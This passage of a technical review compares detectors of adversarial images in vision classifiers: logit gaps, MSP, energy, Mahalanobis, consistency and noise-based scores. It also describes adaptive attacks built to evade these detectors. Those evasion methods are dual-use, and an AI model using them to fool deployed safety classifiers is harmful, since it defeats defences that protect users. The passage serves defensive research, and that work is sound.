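Their detector, Introspection-Net, is a small three-layer neural network rather than a fixed threshold on one logit. It takes all the logits and predicts whether the classifier's answer is correct (1) or incorrect (0). They trained it on 5,000 images from the classifier's own dataset and 700 of each of several other kinds, including each attack, OOD images and ordinary errors. They repeated the experiment with a larger network on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC for each attack, with the share of attacked images missed at a 5% false alarm rate in brackets.

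| Attack | MNIST: MSP | MNIST: Introspection-Net | CIFAR-10: MSP | CIFAR-10: Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.760 (55.1%) | 0.958 (13.8%) | 0.144 (99.9%) | 0.979 (7.3%) |
| FGSM | 0.856 (68.1%) | 0.979 (8.7%) | 0.895 (71.5%) | 0.944 (55.7%) |
| DeepFool | 0.981 (0.0%) | 0.982 (2.9%) | 0.950 (50.8%) | 0.890 (71.6%) |

The MSP column for CIFAR-10 shows that BIM and DeepFool shift MSP in opposite directions. The AUROC of 0.144 on BIM means that BIM images usually have a *higher* MSP than clean ones. Flagging high MSPs instead would raise the AUROC to 0.856 on BIM but lower it to 0.050 on DeepFool. DeepFool images are close to the case that Hendrycks and Gimpel described, with an average MSP of only 54.0%, compared with 94.8% for correctly classified images.

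Introspection-Net doesn't require choosing a direction because it learns from examples of each attack. Aigrain and Detyniecki acknowledge that this reliance on examples is also its main weakness. They tested it on the same kinds of attack it was trained on, so the table doesn't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar one.

Introspection-Net can also use the overall level of the logits, so its success isn't evidence for the logit gap in particular. For example, it can distinguish logits of 16, 14 and 11 from logits of 6, 4 and 1, which have the same gap and the same softmax output. On MNIST, attacks lowered both the largest and the smallest logits, so this level probably accounts for part of its advantage over the MSP.

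### High logits and the interquartile-range rule

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, produced adversarial images with logits far above the normal range. They started with a photograph of an arctic fox that ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, classified correctly with 99% confidence. They altered it until the network labelled it "radio", then continued altering it. The largest logits for three successive versions were about 100, 500 and 4,000. Genuine images in the ImageNet validation set produced logits of at most about 52, and at most about 23 for the class "radio".

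They call such images *over-optimized*. Their attack followed the gradient of the target's logit directly and had no perturbation budget, so the result only had to be a valid image. The figure of 4,000 is therefore what an attack can reach without a limit on the perturbation, and an attacker who wanted a barely visible change might reach a much lower value.

In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019), the same researchers turned the observation into a detector. The range of genuine logits differs between networks and between classes, so they set a separate threshold for each class. They collect the largest logit of every training image that the network correctly assigns to the class. $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of these values, and the interquartile range (IQR) is $Q_3 - Q_1$. The detector flags an input with predicted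 class $c$ if

$$z_c > Q_3 + k \cdot \text{IQR}.$$

In ordinary statistics, $k = 1.5$ marks mild outliers and $k = 3$ extreme ones. The rule requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and a few extreme training images barely change the threshold.

Suppose nine training images of one class have largest logits of 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 and 22. The 25th percentile is 11 and the 75th is 15, so the IQR is 4. With $k = 1.5$ the threshold is $15 + 6 = 21$, and the rule wrongly flags the genuine image at 22. With $k = 3$ the threshold is 27 and all nine pass. Suppose three attacked images then receive the same label, with largest logits of 4, 20 and 100. Both thresholds catch only the image at 100. The image at 4 is further from the typical genuine value than the image at 20, but it passes because the rule flags only high logits.

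On real data, few genuine images exceed the threshold. With $k = 1.5$, the false positive rate was 0.1% on MNIST, 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and between 0.7% and 1.2% on three ImageNet networks. With $k = 3$, it was at most 0.07% in every case. Ozbulak and colleagues also found the smallest $k$ that flags no genuine image in either the training or the test set, which ranged from 2.2 on MNIST to 4.9 on CIFAR-10 and one of the ImageNet networks. Because they used the test images to choose this $k$, the false positive rate is zero by construction, and new images could still exceed the threshold.

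How many attacks the rule catches is much less clear. For each class, Ozbulak and colleagues made 500 attacked images with BIM and the Carlini–Wagner attack and kept the one with the highest logit. They then calculated how much of the range from zero to that logit lies above the threshold, and averaged over classes:

$$D = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{c=1}^{M} \frac{z_c^{\max} - T_c}{z_c^{\max}},$$

where $M$ is the number of classes, $T_c$ is the threshold and $z_c^{\max}$ is the highest logit of any attacked image in class $c$. The result was 26% on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% on ImageNet. They describe this as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, but it is not a true positive rate, since one extreme image per class determines it. In the invented example, the smallest $k$ that flags no genuine image is 1.75, which gives a threshold of 22. The formula then gives $(100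 - 22)/100 = 78\%$, although the rule catches only one of the three attacks.

### Why further steps widen the gap

The mechanism behind the high logits follows from the loss that most attacks use. Let $c$ be the correct class, and let $y$ be the target vector, with a 1 for class $c$ and 0 for every other class. The cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\ln p_c = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k} - z_c.$$

When one differentiates with respect to the logit $z_j$, the logarithm of the sum contributes $e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is just $p_j$. The term $-z_c$ contributes $-1$ if $j$ is the correct class and nothing otherwise. The gradient is therefore the softmax output minus the target vector,

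$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j,$$

as Begon and Geurts (2021), in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, also write it.

An untargeted attack tries to raise this loss by pushing the correct class's logit down at the rate $1 - p_c$ and every other logit $z_j$ up at the rate $p_j$. If class $i$ is the leading wrong class, its lead over the correct class grows at the rate $p_i + 1 - p_c$, and its lead over another wrong class $j$ grows at the rate $p_i - p_j$. These rates keep the same sign when the image crosses the boundary, and the push gets stronger because $p_i$ rises and $p_c$ falls.

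Suppose an attack has brought the logits to 5, 5 and 1, where the first class is correct. The image is exactly on the boundary. If the attacker could move the logits directly, three gradient steps of size 1 would widen the wrong class's lead from 0 to 1.0, then 2.5, then 4.3. The wrong class's probability would rise from 0.50 to 0.73, then 0.92, then 0.98.

A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class $t$. The target's lead over class $j$ then grows at the rate $1 - p_t + p_j$, which is also always positive but shrinks towards zero as $p_t$ approaches 1. From the same starting point, three steps give leads of 1.0, 1.5 and 1.9. Attacks such as BIM and PGD don't slow down like this, because they use only the sign of each pixel's gradient and take a full step however small the gradient is. The Carlini–Wagner attack compares the logits directly, so its gradient with respect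 to the gap stays constant until the gap reaches the chosen $\kappa$.

In practice an attacker changes pixels, and the network determines how the logits respond. The gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = J^{\top}(p - y),$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the sensitivity of each logit to each pixel. A particular lead may therefore shrink for a step or two. But the loss cannot keep rising unless some wrong class pulls away from the correct one. With $K$ classes, the loss is at most $\ln K$ plus the leading wrong class's lead over the correct class, so a loss of 20 on a ten-class network requires a lead of at least 17.7.

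The gradient is also relevant to Aigrain and Detyniecki's explanation for the low logits. The entries of $p - y$ sum to zero, so the loss pushes some logits up exactly as much as it pushes others down. The average logit fell in their experiment, so the cause must lie in how the network responds to altered pixels.

Their MNIST results nevertheless follow the predicted order. The top logit was lowest for DeepFool (3.4), which stops at the boundary, higher for FGSM (8.8), which takes one large step that can go past it, and highest for BIM (10.8), which keeps optimizing. All three stayed below the clean average of 16.5, perhaps because logits on MNIST are hard to push high. If the ratio was similar in every class, Ozbulak and colleagues' figure of 26% means that even their most extreme MNIST attack exceeded the threshold by only about a third. Their figure of 89% for an ImageNet network corresponds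 to a logit about nine times the threshold.

The name of an attack is therefore not enough to predict the direction. BIM gave low confidence on MNIST and high confidence on CIFAR-10 in the same paper. Results still conflict in 2026. Kalita and Singh report an AUROC as low as 0.023 for the MSP under PGD on CIFAR-10, while *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 0.90 to 0.94 for the same attack and dataset with different networks.

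### When the softmax output rounds to 1

If an attack continues long enough, the MSP stops changing while the logits keep growing. With two classes and a gap $g$, the top probability is $1/(1 + e^{-g})$, which is 0.9933 at a gap of 5 and 0.99995 at a gap of 10. In 32-bit arithmetic, it rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. Ozbulak and colleagues proved in 2018 that, at limited precision, raising the largest logit beyond that point does not change the softmax output. This is why the three "radio" images all had a confidence of 1 although their largest logits differed by a factor of 40.

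Saturation can happen early in an attack. In 2019, Ozbulak and colleagues ran BIM and the Carlini–Wagner attack on ResNet-50 for 100 steps each and averaged the results over 1,000 attacked images. The confidence reached 100% after a few steps, while the largest logit continued to rise. Unlike a detector that uses the MSP, one that uses the logits can therefore distinguish a gap of 20 from a gap of 2,000.

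An attacker can also raise the largest logit while keeping the confidence low. Ozbulak and colleagues (2018) optimized an image towards two wrong classes at once, pushing harder towards the weaker one at each step. Both logits rose far above the others, so they shared nearly all the probability, and the average confidence stayed at about 0.6. If the remaining classes have negligible probability, that confidence corresponds to a logit gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$.

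The gap and the largest logit give opposite signals for such an image. A detector that flags small gaps would catch it, and the interquartile-range rule might too, but a detector that flags large gaps would miss it. The largest logit is not a reliable alternative, though. Ozbulak and colleagues found that its average falls quickly when the attack is spread over several classes.

### What it costs to look normal

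One response is to flag scores that are too low or too high. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how hard it is for an attacker to keep the score between the two limits. They measured the mean and standard deviation of the KL score on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. They then added a penalty to the attack's loss that grows without bound as the score approaches the edge of a band around that mean. The attack had 1,000 steps of size 1/255 to produce a wrong label with a score inside the band.

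| Allowed distance from the clean mean | $\ell_2$ distortion | $\ell_\infty$ distortion | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.43 | 0.081 | 100% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.38 | 0.103 | 83% |
| ½ standard deviation | 1.08 | 0.101 | 63% |
| ¼ standard deviation | 2.82 | 0.153 | 70% |

Making the softmax output look normal thus required 2.5 to 6.6 times as much Euclidean distortion, and between 17% and 37% of the attacks failed. Neither distortion nor success rate changed steadily with the width of the band. The middle band required less distortion than the widest one, and the narrowest band had a higher success rate than the middle one. This suggests that the results depend partly on how well the optimizer handled the penalty, and that a better attack might have found smaller changes.

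The distortions were also large by later standards. Even without a limit on the score, the largest change to a pixel was 0.081, or about 21 brightness steps out of 255, while later work commonly allows 8. PGD can produce highly confident wrong answers within that smaller budget, so an attacker who only needs to exceed a minimum confidence may need much less distortion than the table shows. Hendrycks and Gimpel concede that attackers can already bypass the softmax detector, but they hope that a combination of detectors would force attackers to make more conspicuous changes.

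The interquartile-range rule is even easier to avoid. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the thresholds can add a limit on the logit to the attack. They consider it unfair to the defender to assume such knowledge, whereas Carlini and colleagues regard an attack that uses it as the proper test. Ozbulak and colleagues therefore propose the rule only as a first check that takes little compute, to be used before a more complex defence.

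A limit on the logit may even reduce the distortion, because the attacker can stop earlier. In the invented example, the image at 20 already has the wrong label and passes the check at 27. By stopping early, the attacker mainly gives up the chance of fooling other networks. When Ozbulak and colleagues created adversarial images on one ImageNet network and tested them on another, more of them fooled the second network as the attack continued and the logits rose. The rule is therefore most likely to hinder an attacker who cannot access the target network and has to keep optimizing an image on a substitute network after it already fools the substitute.

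## Logit, feature and consistency scores compared on the same attacked images

The detectors in the previous section were tested against different attacks on different networks, so their results are hard to compare. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh tested several scores on the same attacked images. They used 14 publicly released convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested each three times with different samples of images, for a total of 42 runs. In every run they attacked 500 test images with ten steps of PGD, at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 per pixel. They did not design the attack to evade any detector.

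They fixed their predictions before running the tests. They expected *consistency* scores, which measure how little the network's output changes when the image changes slightly, to detect attacks better than the MSP and the logit gap. They did not expect these scores to beat energy or the Mahalanobis score on SVHN house numbers, or to beat the MSP either on CIFAR-100 images or at finding ordinary errors.

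### What each score computes

The MSP and the logit gap depend only on differences between logits. The *energy score* also depends on their overall level:

$$\text{energy score} = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

For logits of 6, 4 and 1, the log-sum-exp score is 6.13. Adding 10 to all three logits raises the score to 16.13 but leaves the logit gap and the MSP unchanged. With $K$ classes, the score exceeds the largest logit by at most $\ln K$, which is about 2.3 for ten classes, and is never below it. The largest logit minus the score equals the logarithm of the MSP.

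Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the score for detecting OOD inputs in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They define energy as the negative of this score, so high energy suggests an OOD input. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Averaged over six OOD sets, the energy score missed 33% of OOD images at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 51% for the MSP. The average AUROC improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell slightly on house numbers and textures.

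Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the energy score of familiar images because it pushes up the logit of the correct class. The link is indirect, since adding a constant to every logit of a training image changes its energy score but not its loss. The score can also depend on the class. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get larger logits than others even when the evidence for them is no stronger, so it subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy score.

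The *Mahalanobis score* uses the features $h$ that enter the last layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, define it as

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ in the training data and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. It is the negative squared distance to the closest class mean, with each direction scaled by how much the training features vary along it. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a point 2 units from the mean has a squared distance of 1 in the first direction and 16 in the second.

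Lee and colleagues chose this distance because a softmax confidence can be high for an abnormal input that lies far from the decision boundary. A one-dimensional example shows how. Suppose that two equally common classes have feature means of −1 and +1, with a variance of 1. The log-odds in favour of the second class are then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(h+1)^2 - (h-1)^2\right] = 2h.$$

The squares cancel, leaving a linear function like the difference between two logits. A typical member of the second class, at $h = 1$, has log-odds of 2. At $h = 5$ the log-odds are 10, so the classifier is far more confident, although the input is four standard deviations from the nearest class mean. An input on the boundary, at $h = 0$, has log-odds of 0 but is only one standard deviation from either mean.

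The Mahalanobis score should therefore detect attacks that go far past the boundary better than attacks that stop near it. The results of Lee and colleagues fit this. On one CIFAR-10 network, their full detector had an AUROC of 0.998 on BIM but only 0.834 on DeepFool. That detector combines scores from several layers, whereas Kalita and Singh used only the features that enter the last layer.

Their consistency score needs six altered copies of the image. They rotate it by 2°, raise the brightness by 10%, raise the contrast by 10%, add faint Gaussian noise, blur it slightly, and compress it as a JPEG of quality 75. *Label stability* $S$ is the share of copies that keep the original label, and *confidence deviation* $D$ is the average absolute change in the MSP. The score is

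$$\tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D).$$

If five of the six copies keep the label and the confidence changes by 0.12 on average, the score is $(0.833 + 0.88)/2 \approx 0.86$. A copy that switches to another class with the same confidence lowers $S$ but adds nothing to $D$.

*Feature drift*, which the paper calls embedding drift, is how far the last-layer features move under the same six changes. It measures this movement even when the label and confidence stay the same. It uses only the last layer, unlike detectors such as the one in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which also use earlier layers. Consistency and drift both require seven passes through the network per image, while the MSP, energy and Mahalanobis scores require one.

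### Detecting PGD

The table gives the average AUROC for separating clean images from attacked ones at each budget, and from the two OOD sets.

| Images to detect | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Feature drift | Consistency, six changes | Consistency, noise only | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.723 | 0.914 | 0.829 | 0.583 | 0.761 |
| PGD at 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.800 | 0.936 | 0.800 | 0.224 | 0.774 |
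| PGD at 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.875 | 0.888 | 0.726 | 0.061 | 0.709 |
| SVHN (OOD) | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.768 | 0.841 | 0.910 | 0.684 |
| CIFAR-100 (OOD) | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.801 | 0.811 | 0.844 | 0.846 | 0.725 |

The MSP is worse than chance at every budget because PGD makes the network more confident in the wrong class than it usually is in the right one. As predicted for attacks, consistency beat both the MSP and the logit gap in all 42 runs at all three budgets. Feature drift did better than consistency.

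Energy does no better than the MSP here, although it contains the level of the logits that the MSP lacks. The loss gradient from the previous section suggests why. If an attacker could move the logits of a two-class network directly along that gradient, the energy score would change at the rate

$$(1 - p_c)(1 - 2p_c),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct class. The rate is negative while the correct class leads, zero on the boundary, and positive once the wrong class leads. Further steps past the boundary therefore raise the energy score together with the gap. With ten classes the score is close to the largest logit, so the AUROC of 0.022 also fits the unusually high logits that Ozbulak and colleagues found on attacked images.

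Mahalanobis improves as the attack budget grows, while consistency declines. In the one-dimensional example, a stronger attack pushes the features further beyond the wrong class's mean, which makes the distance more abnormal and widens the gap. By the $\text{gap}/\sqrt{2}$ bound from the first section, which Kalita and Singh also turn into a no-flip certificate, the same mild changes should flip fewer labels. A saturated confidence also barely moves. Feature drift doesn't depend on a flip, which may be why it holds up better than consistency. At 4/255, Mahalanobis and consistency have the same AUROC, so the six extra passes for consistency bring no improvement.

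The column for noise alone shows how much the choice of image changes affects detection. At 8/255, the attacked images were more stable than the clean ones under this noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness steps, so most of the useful signal must come from other changes. Kalita and Singh attribute it to smoothing, which partly removes the attacker's perturbation. They found similar evidence on images with noise corruption. There, a score computed from blur alone separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the gap.

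### Ordinary errors and unfamiliar images

On unaltered images, the logit scores detected errors better than consistency did. The MSP separated the same 14 networks' ordinary mistakes from their correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.921 for the logit gap, 0.904 for consistency and 0.781 for label stability alone. Consistency beat the MSP in only 3 of the 42 runs. It also did worse on average in every other group of networks, including vision transformers and convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet.

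Whether the label flips depends on the gap and on how far the image change moves the logits. One pass on the original image already gives the gap, so consistency can add information only if the logits move further for wrong predictions than for correct ones with similar gaps. Kalita and Singh tested this in 84 runs on networks with fixed ImageNet features. They sorted each run's images into ten groups by gap and measured how well the size of the logit movement separated correct from wrong predictions within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance. On clean data, a flipped label therefore mostly indicates that the gap was small.

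One of the predictions failed on clean images. Averaging the confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies gave an AUROC of 0.939 for finding errors, higher than the MSP's 0.920. This score measures the average output over the copies instead of the disagreement between them, so the result doesn't contradict the explanation, but it still counts as a failure because the prediction included this score.

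Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, had already found a similar contrast using a single image transformation. They measured the KL divergence between the softmax outputs for an image and its mirror image. On ImageNet, this separated clean images from Carlini–Wagner attacks almost perfectly, but it separated ordinary errors from correct predictions less well. Raising the attack's confidence parameter $\kappa$ from 0 to 8 hardly changed the size of the perturbation, but it made the MSP much worse at detecting the attack, while the mirror comparison remained close to perfect.

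A network can also be overconfident on images that no one has attacked. Kalita and Singh tested 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, and found that consistency added more information about errors on the corruptions where the network was more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88). To benefit from this, however, they had to fit the combination of scores on labelled images with the same corruption. When they fitted it on clean images only, the gain in AUROC on noisy images fell from 0.13 to 0.009.

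The scores rank differently again in the OOD rows of the table. Feature drift, the best detector of PGD in the table, reaches only 0.768 on SVHN, below every score except label stability. Six-change consistency does worse than energy and Mahalanobis on SVHN and slightly worse than the MSP on CIFAR-100, as predicted. An SVHN house number contains no adversarial perturbation for blur to remove. The noise-only score, which fails badly on PGD, has the highest AUROC in the table on SVHN and beat the MSP there in 39 of 42 runs. Kalita and Singh had not predicted this result, so it deserves more caution than the ones they had predicted.

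### Reversing the score

With an AUROC of 0.023, MSP separates attacked from clean images well but in the wrong direction, since the attacked image has the higher MSP in about 98% of pairs. Flagging high confidence instead would give an AUROC of 0.977 on the same images, better than feature drift's 0.888 at that budget. The reversed score would reach 0.895 at 4/255 but only 0.630 at 2/255.

Reversing the score requires knowing which kind of attack to expect, because BIM and DeepFool gave opposite results on CIFAR-10. Reversal would also make the detector fail on unfamiliar images, lowering its AUROC on SVHN from 0.890 to 0.110. Among clean images, the detector would falsely flag the ones that the network classifies most confidently.

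Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, measured the entropy of the softmax output, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. At the same budget of 8/255, FGSM raised the entropy of the attacked network and PGD lowered it. When they assumed that PGD images would have unusually low uncertainty, this entropy was the best of their scores. But they warn that the assumption uses side information about what the attack did to the network, and that an attacker could make the detector useless by limiting the change in entropy.

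Learning the direction from examples carries the same risk. Lee and colleagues tested an older detector that combines the MSP with an estimate of how densely training features surround the input. Its AUROC on BIM images was 0.968 when they fitted it on BIM, but 0.031 when they fitted it on FGSM, which means it usually ranked BIM images as less likely to be adversarial than unattacked ones. The Mahalanobis detector fitted on FGSM still reached 0.995 on BIM.

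A defender can flag both unusually small and unusually large logit gaps to avoid guessing which an attack will produce. Suppose nearly all clean images have gaps between 3 and 15, and the detector rejects anything outside that range. It catches a DeepFool image with a gap of 0.1 and a PGD image with a gap of 25, but the attacker can aim for the accepted range, as in Hendrycks and Gimpel's test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly states that a successful attack on this type of detector must produce an image that the model classifies with no more confidence than an average clean image and that is no less robust to noise.

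For the gap alone, such an image must exist whenever PGD overshoots. A straight line connects the original image, which the network classifies correctly, to the PGD image, which has a wrong label and a gap of 25. The gap is 0 at the last point on the line where the correct class still ties for first place, and the label is wrong from there to the end. Because the logits change continuously, the gap takes every value between 0 and 25 on that stretch, including 9, which is well inside the accepted range. Every point on the line is also within the perturbation budget, because both ends are. Apart from the effect of rounding pixels to whole brightness steps, the attacker can find a suitable image by running the network at points along the line, without computing another gradient.

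The same argument applies to the MSP, but the image with a gap of 9 might still fail a check on feature drift or consistency. To pass either check, an attacker has to control more than the gap.

### An attack that also seeks stability

Kalita and Singh tested an attacker who knows about the consistency score. The attack maximises

$$\text{CE}(z(x'), y) - \frac{\lambda}{6} \sum_{k=1}^{6} \Big[ \text{CE}(z(T_k x'), \hat y(x')) + \big|c(T_k x') - c(x')\big| \Big],$$

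where CE is the cross-entropy loss, $y$ is the correct class, $T_k$ is one of the six image changes, $\hat y(x')$ is the current prediction and $c$ is the MSP. The first term pushes the prediction away from the correct class. The sum penalises altered copies that disagree with the prediction or change its confidence, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so when the attack computes gradients it treats the compression as if it left the image unchanged. The attacker doesn't know the random noise that the defender will add.

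They ran 20 steps of this attack on four of the 14 networks, again three times each. In the table, "errors found" is the AUROC for separating wrong from correct predictions among the attacked images only.

| Budget | $\lambda$ | Attack success | Attacks detected by consistency (AUROC) | Errors found by consistency | Errors found by MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
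| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

At the strongest setting, detection AUROCs fall to 0.09 and 0.05, far below chance, because the attacked images become more stable than clean ones. But only 6% to 9% of these attacks still change the predicted class, so the AUROCs mostly reflect images whose predicted class stayed the same. Among the attacked images, the consistency score still usually ranks wrong predictions as less stable than correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.82. Kalita and Singh conclude that under this objective the attacker can fool the network or keep its output stable, but rarely both.

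The middle setting, 8/255 with $\lambda = 1$, is more worrying for a defender. The attack's success rate falls by 14 percentage points to 86%, but the detection AUROC also drops from 0.76 to 0.67, leaving the defender with a weak detector.

The way the attack searches may also contribute to its low success rate at $\lambda = 5$. An attacked image has to cross the decision boundary, and even a mild change can flip the label near the boundary, so the penalty tends to be large there. A heavy penalty from the first step could therefore keep the image on the correct side. An attacker might do better by crossing the boundary first and then adding the penalty. Kalita and Singh tested only one objective, and they acknowledge that stronger or differently weighted attacks might succeed at both aims. However, Bahat and colleagues found that targeted attackers who knew about the group's mirror comparison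 needed visible distortion to evade it, which is some independent evidence that evading a consistency check requires larger changes to the image.

The adaptive attack targeted the consistency score, and the paper reports no equivalent test for feature drift or Mahalanobis, so their better results under ordinary PGD are not evidence that they would withstand an attack aimed at them. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) shows that a strong feature-based detector can be fragile. A small change to the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image moved its OOD score from about 300, typical of an unfamiliar image, to about −50, well inside the range of the CIFAR-100 images the detector was supposed to accept.

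Kalita and Singh don't claim adversarial robustness. Their attack tests use small CIFAR-10 images and pretrained networks, each trained once, so the three runs per network vary the sampled images and the noise but not the training. They deliberately kept the six image changes mild. Stronger changes made consistency worse at detecting ordinary errors, and its AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.755 at the highest strength. To check that the changes preserve an image's content, they used a vision-language model rather than people. It assigned the original class to all 360 altered images and 60 clean ones, which came from three datasets.

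## How the logit gap changes under random noise

A consistency score checks whether an image keeps its label and confidence after a mild change. Roth and colleagues instead add random noise to an image many times and record how much the logit of each other class gains on that of the predicted class. These gaps can change long before the label or confidence does. On clean images the logits drift in no particular direction, while on attacked images the true class's logit tends to gain on the predicted class's.

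### From logit differences to an alarm

Let $i$ be the predicted class and $j$ any rival. The difference $z_j - z_i$ is negative, because $i$ leads. Adding noise $\eta$ to the image $x$ shifts this difference by

$$g_{ij}(x,\eta) = \big[z_j(x+\eta) - z_i(x+\eta)\big] - \big[z_j(x) - z_i(x)\big],$$

which is positive if $j$ has gained on $i$.

Some gain is normal, since noise makes most classifiers a little less certain, and it blurs some pairs of classes more than others. Roth and colleagues therefore compute the mean $\mu_{ij}$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_{ij}$ of the shift separately for every pair, over many clean training images of class $i$ and many draws of noise. The score of class $j$ is the standardised shift, averaged over the noise:

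$$\bar g_{ij}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\!\left[\frac{g_{ij}(x,\eta) - \mu_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}}\right].$$

Each pair also has its own threshold $\tau_{ij}$, and the test flags the image if

$$\max_{j \neq i}\,\big(\bar g_{ij}(x) - \tau_{ij}\big) \geq 0.$$

The class that attains the maximum is the test's guess at the true class. If no class reaches its threshold, the original label stands.

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a truck so that the network gives "cat" a logit of 12, "truck" 5 and "dog" 2. Over the noisy copies, the three logits average 9, 6 and 4. The gap between "cat" and "truck" has shrunk from 7 to 3, a shift of 4. If this shift has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean cat images, the standardized score for "truck" is 3.5. The gap between "cat" and "dog" has shrunk from 10 to 5, a shift of 5, but if that shift has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of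 2 on clean cat images, the score for "dog" is only 1. With a threshold of 3 for both pairs, the test flags the image and predicts "truck", although "cat" still has the highest average logit.

A score of 3.5 can't be interpreted with a normal distribution table, because $\sigma_{ij}$ is the standard deviation for a single noisy copy and the score averages over many, so the thresholds have to be set from data. Roth and colleagues choose the thresholds that catch the most attacks on held-out images while keeping the false positive rate (FPR) below 1%. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, each with its own threshold, and the total allowance of 1% can be divided among them in many ways. The held-out set contained attacked images as well as clean ones, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the test as "completely attack agnostic".

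The test draws noise from uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli distributions at several magnitudes. It uses 256 noisy copies of the input for each source and magnitude, then takes a majority vote across the sources. A single well-chosen source with fewer copies did almost as well in about a tenth of the time, but each noisy copy still requires another pass through the network.

### Why noise might undo an attack

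Roth and colleagues conjecture that common attacks overfit to the exact image. Adding noise to an attacked image gives the same result as adding the attacker's perturbation to a noisy original, because the order of addition doesn't matter. The network usually classifies the noisy original correctly, and the perturbation works less well on it because the attacker computed it for the original without noise. The true class's logit therefore regains some of what it lost relative to the wrong class's logit.

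Their plots of the region around attacked images fit this account. They averaged the network's output over planes spanned by the attack direction and random directions perpendicular to it. The wrong class occupied a narrow cone around the attack direction, and the true class surrounded that cone. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* similarly describes the boundary around natural images as close in a few directions and farther away in most. It cites an experiment in which random changes rarely altered the labels of clean images but altered those of most images attacked with the one-step FGSM.

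The attacked image is also much closer to its original than to any other image. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, its distance to the original was on average 0.075 times its distance to the nearest other image in the training or test set. Roth and colleagues take this as a reason to expect noise to favour the original class. The cone is a better explanation, because nearly every direction out of it leads into the region of the true class. The noise can't be carrying the image back to the original, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction of the original (the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.02).

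A short calculation shows what property of the network the test picks up. If the noise has mean zero and a small variance $s^2$ in every pixel, expanding the logit difference around $x$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[g_{ij}(x,\eta)\big] \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\,\nabla^2 (z_j - z_i),$$

where $\nabla^2$ is the sum of the second derivatives over all pixels. The first-order term has averaged out. If the logits were linear in the image, noise would shift each copy but leave the average where it was, and the test would see nothing. What it detects is curvature, that is, a wrong class whose lead falls away on most sides. In a piecewise linear network the second derivatives are zero inside each piece, so the noise must be large enough to carry the image into neighbouring pieces.

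In feature space, the shift is

$$g_{ij}(x,\eta) = (w_j - w_i)\cdot\big(h(x+\eta) - h(x)\big),$$

where $h$ is the last-layer feature vector and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the class weights. The test thus asks how far noise moves the features along the line that separates two classes. Roth and colleagues found that an attack moves the features much farther than random noise of about the same size, and mostly along the weight difference between the wrong class and the true one. Noise then moved the features of attacked images along such a direction more than it moved those of natural images.

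Reading only the noisy copy's label would not have been enough in these experiments. As the noise increased, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other rival to the predicted class, but it never became the highest.

### The distance to the boundary

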